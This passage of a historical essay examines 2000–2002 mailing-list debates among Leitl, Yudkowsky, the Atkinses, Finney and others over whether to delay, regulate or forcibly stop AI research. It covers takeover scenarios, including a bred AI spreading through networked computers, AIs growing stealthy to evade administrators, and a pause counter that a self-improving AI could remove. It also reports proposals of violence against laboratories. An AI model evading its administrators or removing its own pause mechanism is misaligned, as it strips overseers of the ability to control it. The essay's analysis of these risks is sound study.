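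Hanson attacked the argument by comparing it with a post from a week earlier, in which Yudkowsky had criticized the EarthWeb. In this science-fiction scheme, people all over the world make decisions through online markets, with more and more help from software. Yudkowsky had objected that such a network could make stupid mistakes about emotional issues. Hanson called the combined position the "Spock theory of who to trust", after the unemotional science officer in *Star Trek*. He argued that if the public realized that scientists knew better, nobody would bet against them, and scientists would in effect run the EarthWeb already. In his view, Yudkowsky wanted to impose on people a choice that they would not make for themselves.

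Hanson's criticism is fair, because Yudkowsky had judged the public by its mistakes and scientists by their intentions. But market prices would probably understate the danger of an AI killing everyone, even if many traders believed in it, because anyone who bet on that outcome could never collect the winnings.

Yudkowsky mixed two independent arguments. One was that the people able to build an AI deserve trust. The other was the inevitability argument, that nobody can stop the first successful team, which he added at the end with the remark that "it's not like I have a choice". Either argument, if correct, would be reason enough not to try to stop that team.

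His correction less than an hour later relied much more on inevitability. He wrote that he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever built the first AI, but that he had no choice, because any system of coercion would only make the situation worse. All he could do, he said, was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

Writing up the safety work would help whichever team won, provided it read the results. Trying to be first makes sense only if the other teams are likely to do worse. He had just said that another team should be able to succeed with only part of what he knew, which gave him less reason to race.

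He did not explain why coercion would make the situation worse, but one plausible reason is that enforcers would find the laboratories that worked openly, which are probably more careful on average than the hidden ones. Threatening to bomb laboratories would then punish the careful teams first and teach the others to hide better. This is a strong argument against bombing but a much weaker one against licences and inspections, which give an open laboratory a lawful way to continue.

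### A licence to kill

In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 1 October, Leitl defended himself by comparing what would happen if each side were wrong. He wrote that if he was wrong, some researchers who would not listen would be dead, whereas if they were wrong, the dead would fill planets across millions of light years, counting any aliens the AI reached. He concluded, "Dunno, these odds sound good to me".

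Yudkowsky replied that Leitl's mistake would do more harm than that, because without the AI, grey goo might wipe out everyone on the planet. He did not count the aliens, arguing that if one small planet could destroy its neighbours, some other planet would already have destroyed Earth. He added that Leitl's mistake would also involve deliberate murder.

Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if everyone followed Leitl's rule. Under it, people who destroyed genetically modified crops would have done nothing wrong, though they might also have been obliged to bomb the headquarters of Monsanto, the company that sold them. Anyone who distrusted uploading could kill the people working on it. Yudkowsky could kill Leitl immediately, because Leitl might slow down AI in favour of nanotechnology. He doubted that a world which handled new technologies this way would do better than a nonviolent one.

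Leitl answered two hours later that bombing AI laboratories would not leave the world to grey goo, because credible developers of grey goo would be targets too. He saw genetically modified crops differently, because even in the worst case the damage would be far below the "Armageddon scale", though someone altering cold viruses in a weapons laboratory might reach it. He was not sure about the aliens, since a wave of destruction travelling close to the speed of light would arrive without warning, but he thought six billion people were reason enough to act. He wanted a second, third and fourth opinion first, but warned that waiting too long is also a decision and that errors would, regrettably, occur. Yudkowsky had ended with a comic strip in which a boy declares that the end justifies the means and objects when a tiger applies this to him. Leitl replied that he had never claimed to be exempt.

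Besides force, he proposed settling many people in self-sufficient habitats away from Earth, so that neither grey goo nor a germ could kill everyone. He therefore wanted cheap launches and portable ecosystems to be a priority, but he admitted that the habitats would not protect anyone from a superintelligence.

The comparison of mistakes leaves out how likely each one is. Suppose a laboratory employs a hundred people. If only lives count, and only those of the six billion people alive in 2000, killing the staff would be worthwhile to remove a one-in-sixty-million chance of extinction. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for a new technology, so much ordinary research might qualify. Leitl asked for a "convincing" threat, which is a much higher standard, but he gave no figure and didn't say who had to be convinced. He also counted only the researchers among the dead, although a nuclear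 weapon would kill their neighbours and might start a war.

Yudkowsky's objection about a general licence holds even if almost everyone has good judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred governments and armed groups could each attack a laboratory, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless one is about to destroy the world. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them attacks is about 87 per cent, because the most frightened party decides for all the others. Second and third opinions reduce this risk only if attackers are required to get them.

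Yudkowsky did not mention that the same reasoning counts against the builders. If ten laboratories could each switch on a dangerous AI, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing it safe, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one makes that mistake. The team that goes ahead is then likely to be one that is mistaken, so its confidence is poor evidence that it is right. Yudkowsky was prepared to trust any successful team with this decision. Unlike an attacker, a mistaken builder doesn't intend to kill anyone, which is a moral difference, but the people who die have not agreed to the risk in either case.

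The usual solution to both problems is to move the decision from individuals to a public authority that works under rules. Yudkowsky's objection concerns private violence, so it does not apply to such an authority. In 2023 he himself called for governments to enforce a ban on advanced AI, by air strikes on data centres if necessary.

### What Leitl settled for

By 2 October Leitl was describing something much milder. Brian Atkins had told him that the real world had no "Turing Police", the agency in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* that keeps AIs from becoming too intelligent, and that none seemed to be developing. "Perhaps there should be one", Leitl replied, in a message that Atkins quoted. He said the debate had driven him to a position he would once not have dreamt of holding. But he also said he was no good at politics, did not expect the threat to matter for two to three decades,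 and had no plans to campaign.

Samantha Atkins had reminded him of his own argument that giving up technologies does not work. In a passage she quoted on 5 October, he agreed that it does not work for long and said he was not proposing it. He wanted to cull only "the most dangerous branches" of research, by passing and enforcing laws, for a limited time while humanity was most vulnerable.

Leitl explained the reasoning on 3 October, after warning that he had no silver bullet. Evolution had left people with the habits of apes who pull a tail before checking whether there is a tiger on the other end. This was once useful, because only a few apes died and the group learned something. But a few technologies now turn one person's small decision into a disaster for everyone, he argued, so people would have to restrain themselves during the risky period. He thought they could use existing methods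 for managing high-risk projects, and the usual ways of dealing with those who refused. He called this oppressive, nasty and violent, but responsible.

He thought enforcement should be limited, because the new threats would be hard to spot and policing them would soon do more harm than good and provoke people to rebel. Authorities could not contain even most of the danger, but they could reduce the number of places where a catastrophe might start. He hoped that professionals in each field would write their own rules, and praised the Foresight Institute for having begun. He opposed any regulation of AI as long as nothing came close to the threat threshold, since the field was already struggling and programmers did not need "Turing pigs" looking over their shoulders. He even wanted people to push evolutionary methods much further, provided this did not kill everyone.

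This position is far less extreme than nuclear strikes and more defensible. It answers the inevitability argument quite well because it does not require perfect enforcement. If a rule cuts the number of dangerous projects from twenty to five, a catastrophe becomes less likely in any given year, and there is more time to develop uploading or space settlement.

The threshold is the weak point. Leitl had speculated that the winning AI might need only five minutes to take over the world's networks. If so, regulators who wait for an AI to become threatening will be too late, and they need a threshold based on something they can measure before anyone switches the AI on. Leitl did not name such a test in that passage, but his answer to Brian Atkins about enforcement suggested one.

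### Who would watch the code?

On 2 October Finney challenged Brian Atkins's assumption that no Turing Police would appear within twenty years. AI might take longer than that, he wrote, and people were likely to become more aware of the dangers, with Joy's essay only the beginning. Atkins replied late that night that programs advertised as intelligent were already on sale, and he thought governments were extremely unlikely to outlaw this kind of software once it was a huge market. If they wanted to allow better software but forbid the kind that might become a general intelligence, he asked, would they watch every line of code typed by every hacker on the planet? He hoped that by then people would have very strong encryption to protect their privacy.

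Finney answered within the hour, stressing that he had been predicting restrictions, not recommending them. He had worked on email encryption himself, but he did not think encryption would be enough for hidden groups to succeed. Hackers working together anonymously around the world would face a task far harder than any existing open-source project, for a distant, hypothetical reward. Only people who saw AI as the supreme goal of their lives would keep going. He expected such efforts to be small, badly coordinated and much slower than open research. Since he thought AI would take a long time to develop even in the best case, he rated their chances as low.

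Finney answers the picture of 20,000 students in dormitories well, because he considers who would be left after a ban and how fast they would work, which Vinge had not done. But his argument depends on AI needing a large effort. Fabulich had suggested in March that someone with big enough computers might find an AI by brute-force search. If so, a small secret group might not be at much of a disadvantage.

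Unlike Finney, Samantha Atkins thought a ban on AI research extremely unlikely. AI was already crucial to the work people used it for, she argued, and it would be foolish to throw it all out for fear of superintelligence. Programmers also could not keep writing code by hand indefinitely. Programs would have to organize and improve themselves, and would probably grow more general and more aware as they did. If she was right, ordinary software would gradually become the kind a ban would forbid, and inspectors reading the code would find no clear line between the two.

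Leitl's answer focused on hardware. On 3 October he wrote to Brian Atkins that intelligence was not only a software problem. As long as the available hardware could store too few bits, or change them too slowly, even the best possible program would not go beyond human scale. On 6 October he named the two bottlenecks as fast enough hardware with enough memory, and a way to program it to act intelligently.

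A limit on hardware has practical advantages over a limit on code. Unlike code, a computer can't be emailed or hidden by encryption. It takes up space, uses electricity and has to be manufactured. Inspectors would not need to understand a program to see that a machine was too small to run a superhuman mind. The rule would also leave ordinary programmers alone, which Leitl wanted.

But Leitl gave no number for the threshold, and at the time nobody could have calculated one with much confidence, because estimates of the brain's computing power still differed enormously. Better software would lower the threshold by letting the same machine do more, and cheaper chips would bring it within reach of more people. Leitl asked how much hardware the average hacker would have by 2020. He also thought the internet's computers combined were "certainly adequate" already, so a worm, a program that copies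 itself from one computer to the next, might gather enough hardware without its author owning any. A hardware limit would therefore have to come with much better network security.

The other difficulty was who would enforce restraint. Rogers opposed Turing Police on principle and also thought them useless. He considered an arms race plausible, with each government expanding its own AI as fast as it could while still theoretically controlling it. He noted that scientists have a poor record of making technology serve their intentions rather than those of people with money and power. That counts against trusting the engineers, because a benevolent programmer may have no say in when and how an army uses the program. It is just as much a problem for Leitl, who wanted the state to cull dangerous research but said on 4 October that the real dangers lay especially in military research.

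### The charge of inconsistency

Leitl's own interest was molecular circuitry, computer parts built from single molecules. When he told Brian Atkins this, Yudkowsky asked, "Didn't you just say those labs should be nuked?" Atkins thought Leitl must have serious cognitive dissonance, since his chosen field might open Pandora's box. Yudkowsky was also puzzled about what Leitl did want. In a passage Atkins quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, Leitl expected AI, nanotechnology and perhaps uploading all to end in disaster.

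Leitl replied on 4 October that people would need the same hardware to run uploads, and that uploading was about the only thing that could save them in the long run. He said self-assembling circuits were useless for making grey goo. They could help someone design a virus, but he thought effective defences were within reach. He said he was not responsible if irresponsible people misused the hardware, and joked that he was unlikely to make any measurable difference himself.

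That joke is the inevitability argument, which Leitl would not have accepted from de Garis. If a researcher is excused because his contribution is small, then so is nearly everyone working on AI.

Yudkowsky attacked the sentence about responsibility. Leitl then made a better case by comparing molecular circuitry with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different sources. That technique could be used to save a sick girl from leukaemia or to give her Ebola. Molecular circuitry, he argued, was likewise necessary for uploads but unfortunately also very useful for superhuman AI. He objected to building the AI before uploads existed, and compared people who did so to Rabbi Loew, who in Jewish legend made a man out of clay. He thought uploads were much less dangerous because they would start out more slowly. He proposed agreeing to disagree and hoped they were both wrong.

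Yudkowsky answered that the inventors of recombinant DNA were responsible for both the cure and the disease, and that they were right to go ahead because the good done by technology has almost always outweighed the bad. But people have that history only because no invention has killed everyone, so it is little help in judging a technology that might. It can't support Leitl's circuits or Yudkowsky's AI if either carries that kind of risk.

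Leitl's distinction was partly justified, because a better chip does nothing until someone uses it, whereas he feared that a self-improving AI would cause harm on its own. But his work conflicted with his own theory of enforcement, since he was trying to improve the hardware whose limits, he had said, kept AI below human scale. He also believed that breeding a mind needed little understanding, while an upload requires a detailed scan of a human brain as well as a machine to run it. On those assumptions, better chips would probably make AI possible before uploading, which was the order he wanted to avoid. He could have argued for faster research on scanning, or for keeping the most powerful machines under control until uploading worked, but in these posts he did neither.

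### Goertzel's lack of concern

In the message about cognitive dissonance, Brian Atkins argued that the Singularity Institute should be the least of Leitl's worries, since de Garis was just waiting for faster processors. He also forwarded a post by Goertzel from SL4, another mailing list on the Singularity. Someone there had asked Goertzel whether he was worried about runaway AI. He answered that he had no big concerns about an AI becoming evil for reasons of its own, and worried more about evil humans using AI. He had no idea what machine psychology would be like once AIs were no longer mainly servants, and admitted that his optimism was only the intuition of his "little human brain". He wondered whether individuals could do more than nudge an inexorable process one way or the other, and said a global authority that admitted only compassionate AIs to the internet would never work, since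 nobody owned the network.

Leitl said he had the opposite concern. Nobody could misuse a superhuman AI, he argued, because nobody could use one, any more than a mouse in the bushes could use a person. He would not rely on anyone's intuition about this and wanted "cold, hard numbers" from serious modelling. He also rejected the idea that AIs on the internet would grow up as helpful servants. Once they had begun improving themselves, system administrators would try to hunt them down and take away their hardware, which would favour the stealthy and cunning ones.

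Leitl had no numbers either, and his claim about misuse applies only to an AI that is already far beyond humans. People could still misuse a less advanced one, so Goertzel's worry about them is reasonable. Goertzel's post is also good evidence that somebody other than Yudkowsky was likely to go ahead, and it shows how hard Yudkowsky's test of trust would be to apply. Goertzel's company had argued at length about how to make its programs moral, so he presumably passed the test of "basic concern", but he was going ahead on intuition.

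Leitl did not ask the institute to close. He was reassured that it avoided evolutionary methods and had few resources, and he asked Brian Atkins whether it would keep its AI offline.

### Samantha Atkins on consent and ordinary mistakes

Samantha Atkins also wanted safeguards, but she thought Leitl had started in the wrong place. Earlier in the thread she had complained that the researchers he was ready to kill were a large part of humanity's hope of getting beyond its limits. In her long reply on 5 October, she argued that culling research without popular support or a clear idea of where people wanted to go would itself be dangerous. She wanted a positive vision of the future that would win over most researchers and much of the public. She warned that people who heard only about wondrous machine minds, and nothing about how they would look after themselves and their children, were likely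 to be "marching in the streets with torches".

Leitl doubted that people would accept delayed gratification. She replied that leaders had sold it to whole generations, and gave the Soviet Union as an example, though not a healthy one. The example is weak, since the Soviet state also relied heavily on force. More practically, she suggested choosing goals that also benefit people in the short term. In another post that morning she proposed introducing AI into work gradually, while making sure people had their needs met and something sane to do as machines took over their tasks.

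Her vision might persuade most researchers, but Leitl worried about the few it would not reach. He wrote that some bright children would grow up wanting to destroy themselves and everyone else, and suggested, partly in jest, screening to identify such people early and lock them up. She said this would not work, because people who are not sick also make extremely dangerous decisions without foreseeing the consequences, and the occasional psychopath was not the main worry. She thought open research would help others notice both dangerous projects and disturbed researchers in time.

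This is probably the most useful reply in the thread. If ordinary people cause most disasters by mistake, locking up the dangerous few leaves most of the danger in place. Relying on benevolent scientists, as Yudkowsky hoped to, does not solve the problem either, because they can be just as wrong about how a machine will behave. Letting other people see the work and object before it is too late does help. But openness also shows careless teams how to proceed, and she did not say what should happen if a team heard the objections and carried on. Someone would then have to be able to stop the team, which makes Leitl's legislation relevant again.

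She accepted that the aim was for humans to become the superhuman minds rather than create something separate. Leitl fully supported this. He noted that the same feedback loop would operate, but it would start with a human, so compassion should survive at least the first few steps. They disagreed about how much time people had. He wanted a temporary restriction until the vulnerable period was over, but she doubted that anyone could say when that would be. She thought people would remain very vulnerable until everyone had a backup copy of themselves.

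She also warned against building a superintelligence in a basement and "springing it on the world one fine morning". She thought this would create the most fear and the greatest chance of a really bad outcome, whereas people who had worked alongside AI for years might have learned to trust it. She was answering Brian Atkins, whose institute had decided that summer not to work in the open.

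## 2001 and 2002: would delay lower the risk?

By the end of 2000 Leitl wanted only a temporary restriction on the most dangerous research, and he returned to the idea the following spring. On 30 April 2001 another subscriber, Aleks Jakulin, listed what a project would need to build a seed AI, from better programming languages to a framework that would let many people contribute. Leitl told him not to build one, saying that an AI was too complex for humans to write and that a real one would eat the world with everybody on it.

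The argument continued that day under the title "Keeping AI at bay". Leitl said he did not have to be certain of disaster, because a non-negligible probability was enough to make the attempt a monumentally bad idea. He thought Joy was right about this, but rejected the word "relinquishment" and asked people to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied that this was too much to ask until Leitl explained why slowing down lowers the risk, in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it raises it.

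That was a fair demand, because waiting is useful only if something happens in the meantime that makes people safer. Over the next fourteen months, Leitl tried to say what that would be.

### What "ready" meant

Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, asked how anyone would know when they were ready. Leitl replied on 1 May that by ready he meant less vulnerable. He argued that hardware was improving much faster than people's ability to program it, so a growing share of the world's computing power was being wasted on "buggy, bloated pieces of man-made code". Molecular electronics and faster networks would widen the gap. Then somebody would find a much better way to use the machines, by breeding software on them, and the result would get into the network. It could spread into the unused capacity without waiting for anyone to build more computers.

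Suppose the best possible program needs a certain amount of computing power to match a person, and the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years. If somebody finds the program as soon as one large machine can run it, the world has a single AI. If the discovery comes twenty years later, a machine of the same price can immediately run about a thousand copies, or one copy a thousand times as fast. Researchers now call this a hardware overhang.

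Leitl expected uploading to take longer. The brain has no clean design for an engineer to simplify, so the first uploads would have to simulate individual neurons in detail, which would make them slow and use a lot of power. He thought an AI that had evolved on the same hardware would be many orders of magnitude more efficient. Researchers could eventually find a more compact way to represent a brain, but they had little idea how. If nobody held AI back, it would therefore arrive first, while people were still biological and easy to kill.

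He wanted AI to wait until people had moved onto the same hardware and become hard to tell apart from AIs. He knew that some would refuse, and compared them to passengers who stay on a platform that the departing train takes apart. He wondered whether to upload them against their will and give the copies a day or two to decide whether to keep existing, which he called a tough choice. He admitted that the first uploads might get impatient with everyone else, "in which case we're dead meat, too".

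The plan might also require waiting beyond the first uploads. If they ran far less efficiently than an AI, they could not compete with one for the same computers until they had redesigned themselves to run about as efficiently.

### Would the jump be sudden?

Leitl's fear depended on software lagging far behind hardware until a single discovery closed the gap. Sandberg agreed that there was a gap, since at the time it was cheaper to buy a faster machine than to improve a slow program, but he asked why it should close suddenly. If chips stopped improving for a while, he suggested, companies would have a strong incentive to use them better, and the gap might narrow in steps.

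Leitl answered that he was extrapolating from four or five decades in which software had lagged, and that only two or three remained. He thought the field had already settled into dogma and ignored unusual methods that looked unproductive in the short run. New kinds of chips would make ordinary programs run much faster with little effort, which would hide their remaining inefficiency. He also gave two reasons to expect a jump: someone could breed better ways of making the random changes, so that the method improved itself, and the product could then take over computers across the network.

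He even hoped for an accident in which a mindless worm learned to find security holes, brought down the internet and crippled much of the world economy, because engineers would then have to patch the holes. If this happened early enough, a later and cleverer program could seize fewer machines.

Leitl conceded that there would be no explosion if one of the neglected methods gave impressive results early, because everyone would drop their old tools and rush to it. Something like this later happened with neural networks, which had been a minority interest for decades. In the 2010s they began to beat other methods at tasks such as recognizing images, and companies adopted them and bought computing power specially to train them. A better training method could still bring a jump, because nobody knows how far the present ones are from the best possible, but the hardware is already being used.

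Sandberg himself had tried to breed the rules for making changes. In a reply that Leitl quoted on 2 May, he called this a very hard problem, because a rule that is good for one task is useless for another. He also saw no evidence that computing power alone made programs smarter. That opinion has held up less well, since language models of broadly similar design have become much more capable when developers trained them with more computing power.

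Leitl joked that he could hardly get away with half-baked arguments if Sandberg spotted even the subtle tricks. He conceded that there seemed to be a barrier to getting started, one that "might take several decades of hard work to pierce". He blamed the poor results so far on tiny populations and fixed rules for change, though he called this pure speculation.

Damien Sullivan, who had questioned runaway growth in 1998, doubted the evidence that breeding worked so well. He discussed a well-known chip whose circuit had evolved rather than been designed. The circuit was remarkably compact, and one part seemed unconnected to the rest, but the circuit worked only within a small range of temperatures. He asked whether one evolved under varied conditions would look more ordinary. On 4 May Sullivan objected to "defeatism about the human brain", which he thought made people turn to natural selection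 too early. If people could design intelligent software after all, they might fill the unused hardware gradually.

Leitl's delay of several decades creates problems for both sides. It would give researchers time to develop uploading, but it would make Friendly AI less likely to arrive before nanotechnology, the order Yudkowsky hoped for. On Leitl's own theory, unused capacity would also build up during those decades, making the eventual jump larger.

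### The arithmetic of 30 April

In reply to the request to wait, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can eliminate existential risks entirely, so the aim should be to make them as small as possible. He claimed that people who cannot tolerate any such risk choose badly. They will prefer a policy with a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk to one with a definite 20 per cent risk. He thought Joy reasoned this way. In Joy's case, the 1 per cent is the chance that relinquishment works, and the 60 per cent is the risk if it fails and rogue groups develop AI or nanotechnology in secret.

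The total risk of the second policy is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, or 59.4 per cent, nearly three times the risk of going ahead.

The method is sound, and it shows the flaw in Leitl's claim that a non-negligible probability of disaster is enough to rule out building AI. Refusing to build it may also lead to disaster, so the two risks have to be compared. But the conclusion depends on the figures, which Yudkowsky invented as an illustration. The version he published that June compares the same 20 per cent with 85.5 per cent (a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk), and he did not derive those figures either.

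Delay has a chance *p* of working, going ahead carries a risk *g*, and a failed delay leaves a risk *f*. If a successful delay removes the risk completely, the total risk of delay is (1 − *p*) × *f*, which is lower than *g* when *p* is greater than 1 − *g*/*f*. With Yudkowsky's figures of 20 per cent for *g* and 60 per cent for *f*, delay is safer if its chance of success is more than two-thirds. If *f* were only 25 per cent, that threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The last column below assumes that even a successful delay leaves a 10 per cent risk.

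| Risk after a failed delay (going ahead: 20%) | Chance of success needed if success leaves no risk | Chance needed if success leaves a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 88% |
| 60% | 67% | 80% |
| 25% | 20% | 33% |
| 20% | any | any |

The risk of going ahead matters just as much. In March 2000 Yudkowsky had given his Sysop at least a 30 per cent chance of working, which allows a risk as high as 70 per cent. If the risk was 70 per cent, even a delay that was certain to fail would be no worse than going ahead, unless its failure raised the risk.

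Leitl was also asking for something easier than the policy in the example. A 1 per cent chance of success might be a reasonable estimate for persuading the whole world to give up a technology for ever, but slowing the most dangerous projects for some decades is more likely to succeed, at least in part. Yudkowsky therefore needed to show that even a modest attempt would make things much worse.

### The argument in "Creating Friendly AI"

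On 15 June 2001, the Singularity Institute issued *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of nearly book length. Most of it is about how to design an AI that wants to be friendly and keeps wanting this as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who need to restrain an AI that has stopped wanting this have already failed. The last chapter is about which policy changes would make the first powerful AI more likely to be friendly.

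His main argument against delay was that building an AI takes less brilliance as computers improve. Anyone who managed it with the machines of 2001 would have to be a genius and would probably understand Friendliness as well. Later any good programmer might do it, and with enough computing power someone might do it by accident. Making the AI friendly does not get easier in the same way, because it depends on understanding rather than speed. Each year of delay therefore lets less capable people attempt something just as difficult. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after computers became powerful enough for any AI at all.

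Leitl's theory of unused hardware strengthens this argument. He could not avoid the problem by also slowing hardware, because uploads needed better hardware than AI did.

The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is its assumption that understanding would not improve during a delay. He wrote that postponing research on Friendly AI would not make the problem easier, which is true, but people could delay building AI while continuing that research. His own list of the relevant factors implies that inventing a theory takes more intelligence than applying one, so if somebody worked out the theory during the delay, less brilliant builders could use it. Whether delay lowered the risk would then depend on whether the theory or the hardware advanced faster, and he did not estimate the speed of either.

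His second argument was that Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology, because success with Friendly AI would reduce the danger of nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger of AI. A Friendly AI working as a researcher could, for example, eagerly develop defences against nanomachines and refuse to develop weapons. He had claimed elsewhere that AI is intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but called that beside the point.

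Suppose that AI carries a 20 per cent risk, nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk, and a Friendly AI would remove the nanotechnology risk completely. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if AI comes first, and 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, if nanotechnology does. This supports Yudkowsky's view that AI should come first. But if the extra years cut the risk of AI to less than about 11 per cent, nanotechnology first becomes the safer order. If nanotechnology carries a risk of 20 per cent or more, no amount of preparation for AI can make that order safer. Yudkowsky greatly feared nanotechnology, so his conclusion was consistent with his beliefs, but someone who thought nanotechnology was distant or manageable had no reason to share his conclusion.

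Yudkowsky also worried that if governments outlawed AI research, or the public came to see it as irresponsible, the leading project would more likely belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about Friendliness. If research stayed legal and respectable, he thought a careful project need not fall behind, because he expected the work on Friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the AI. This would change if computing power became so abundant that breeding an AI worked as well as designing one. A project that ignored Friendliness would then win. He thought humanity might survive in that case with ten leading projects competing, but not with a hundred. Leitl expected breeding to work, so on his premises even Yudkowsky's book gives a reason to reduce the number of projects.

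Yudkowsky feared that a regulatory committee would choose rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, and would have trouble checking compliance with the rules that mattered. An inspector can find out whether a nanomachine's blueprint is encrypted, but can hardly tell whether programmers have been honest with themselves while teaching an AI. He compared this to a law requiring well-organized code, which could only make bad programmers write code that looked organized. This is a good objection to a law that tries to guarantee friendliness, but a weaker one to a required delay or a limit on hardware, which inspectors could check more easily.

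He accepted that a review board could help if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He thought the damage to all the other projects would outweigh the benefit, and preferred to trust the process by which the smartest researchers ended up with the most advanced projects. But a regulator most needs to stop the worst of the leading projects, since one careless success would be enough to kill everyone.

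He argued that relinquishment depended on a "we" that did not exist. A humanity able to agree not to develop AI could end world hunger much more easily. If most countries banned AI, computers would keep improving until the countries that had refused could build it, then factions, and finally a lone hacker. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons first, as a test case. He said relinquishment makes sense only if a few years of delay are worth having the technology first appear in the wrong hands. Leitl could have accepted that condition, because he placed great value on a few decades of delay.

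Instead of either policy, Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", which means accelerating the technology you want to come first. This requires no coercion and is useful before its supporters have any political power. The same advice would suit someone who wanted uploading first.

### A pause inside the project

The book does propose one kind of delay, a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that suddenly began improving very fast would slow down so that the programmers could catch up. In March 2000 Yudkowsky had rejected the idea of an AI that paused partway through its growth.

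A simple version would count improvements. If the system normally made about 1,000 improvements a day, it would stop trying to improve itself and call the staff once 50,000 had accumulated without a programmer's approval. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. He thought that any self-improving system should have such a counter, even a primitive one, because it was easy to build and gave a nonzero chance of surviving a takeoff nobody had expected. A more mature AI would have to understand and agree with the pause, since it could otherwise remove the counter.

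Rivals limited how long the pause could last. Yudkowsky wrote that a controlled ascent should be fast enough not to give a significant advantage to a project that ignored Friendliness, and that a shorter lead would require a faster ascent. His safeguard would therefore weaken as other teams caught up, and an agreement among the leading teams to wait would strengthen it. He argued that coordinated delay could not be achieved, but if it could, his project had much to gain from it.

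He also wanted any team that found itself in the middle of a takeoff to call the institute's specialist in Friendliness, who should tell no one else, not even him, because the news might start a panic. He thought a public takeoff might be possible if society had changed by then. Otherwise a handful of people would decide for everyone how long to wait, which Samantha Atkins had warned against the previous autumn.

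### Bostrom's middle position

Yudkowsky had taken the idea of existential risk from a draft by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had discussed the subject with Joy and received comments from Hanson and Brian Atkins. The published paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), defined such a risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom ranked ways in which intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by how likely he thought they were, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

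Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that people probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He pointed out that an imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but not for nanomachines that copy themselves in nature, because one breach could destroy humanity. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanomachines before the machines themselves.

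This agreed with Leitl about slowing down and with Yudkowsky about speeding up. On AI itself, Bostrom mostly sided with Yudkowsky. He wrote that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting it early would help with other risks, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading people instead of building an AI, nanotechnology would help a great deal and the order might have to change. Leitl thought the uploading route was important, but Bostrom did not say whether he agreed.

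His argument for early superintelligence has the same gap as Yudkowsky's. Even if people must face a danger eventually, its size may depend on when they face it. AI is also hard to classify under his scheme, because it might be both the most dangerous technology and the best protection. The scheme is more useful for choosing between kinds of AI research. Applying it would mean speeding up work on making AI friendly and slowing work that only made it more powerful. Yudkowsky's selective support covered speeding up the friendly work, but he thought that attempts to slow the other kind would backfire.

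Bostrom was closer to Leitl on the use of force. He imagined that a laboratory had built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler and that other laboratories were about to catch up. In this scenario, a machine able to destroy the biosphere would be much easier to make than a defence against it. He hoped most countries would agree to temporary limits and thorough monitoring. A country that refused would face pressure and then, as a last resort, a pre-emptive attack, even if it had not used violence. He thought that going ahead without regulation in that situation would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted the attackers to use no more force than necessary and perhaps to compensate the population afterwards.

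This is much like what Leitl said in September 2000, except that a state or coalition decides, after trying persuasion and with evidence that the danger is close. Bostrom did not apply this reasoning to AI. If one badly programmed superintelligence could also end everything, the same reasoning would seem to apply, unless an early superintelligence is worth the risk.

Bostrom also suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding an existential disaster. Yudkowsky's comparison of 59.4 with 20 per cent follows the same rule. Leitl could accept it too, since he disagreed with them about the numbers and what people might achieve by waiting.

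### Leitl's list

In March 2002 Leitl listed measures that would make people less vulnerable, which Samantha Atkins (2002) quoted in her reply. Anyone breeding AI programs would have to keep the machines off the network and wipe them before using them for anything else. Engineers would harden the internet, partly by paying hackers who broke into it. Nobody would make an AI smarter than a chimpanzee or a dog "until we're good and ready". Someone would track AI researchers, sales of computer clusters, and what the buyers used them for. Meanwhile research on uploading and on settling space would get much more support. The first small group of uploads would act as regulators and help everyone else to follow. When as many people as possible were safe, the restrictions would end.

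Atkins objected to almost every item. She answered "NO" to the tracking because she thought freedom was more important than watching everyone who might be a little scary, and that progress would suffer if researchers needed permission for anything new. She suspected that uploading might be impossible without a capable AI, and doubted that minds made for physical bodies would be healthy without bodies. She wanted to put more effort into improving living people and the ways they work with computers.

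She also asked what readiness would look like. Leitl answered that it would mean a few million to a billion uploads, preferably off the planet. That range is enormous and he didn't specify how capable the uploads should be, but Joy had named no condition at all for ending his restrictions. Leitl added that he still wanted fewer places where a runaway could start, not absolute security. Biologists already worked under rules on recombinant DNA, with severe ones for dangerous germs, and they made progress anyway. He admitted that regulating parts of computer science this way had no precedent.

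This was his best answer to Yudkowsky's demand, since he explained what would happen during the wait and when it would end. It was weakest on who would be in charge, because he now wanted the first uploads to be the regulators, though a year earlier he had worried that they would lose patience with everybody else.

### June 2002: whose AI would it be?

On 8 June, in a thread titled "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?", Lee Corbin wondered what an AI that took over part of the Earth would want. Leitl repeated his proposal in its mildest form, saying that while people remained highly vulnerable, they should slow down experiments with runaway self-improvement, starting with the most dangerous, and develop technologies to make themselves safer. "We might not succeed", he wrote, but he thought it sounded like the most worthwhile route.

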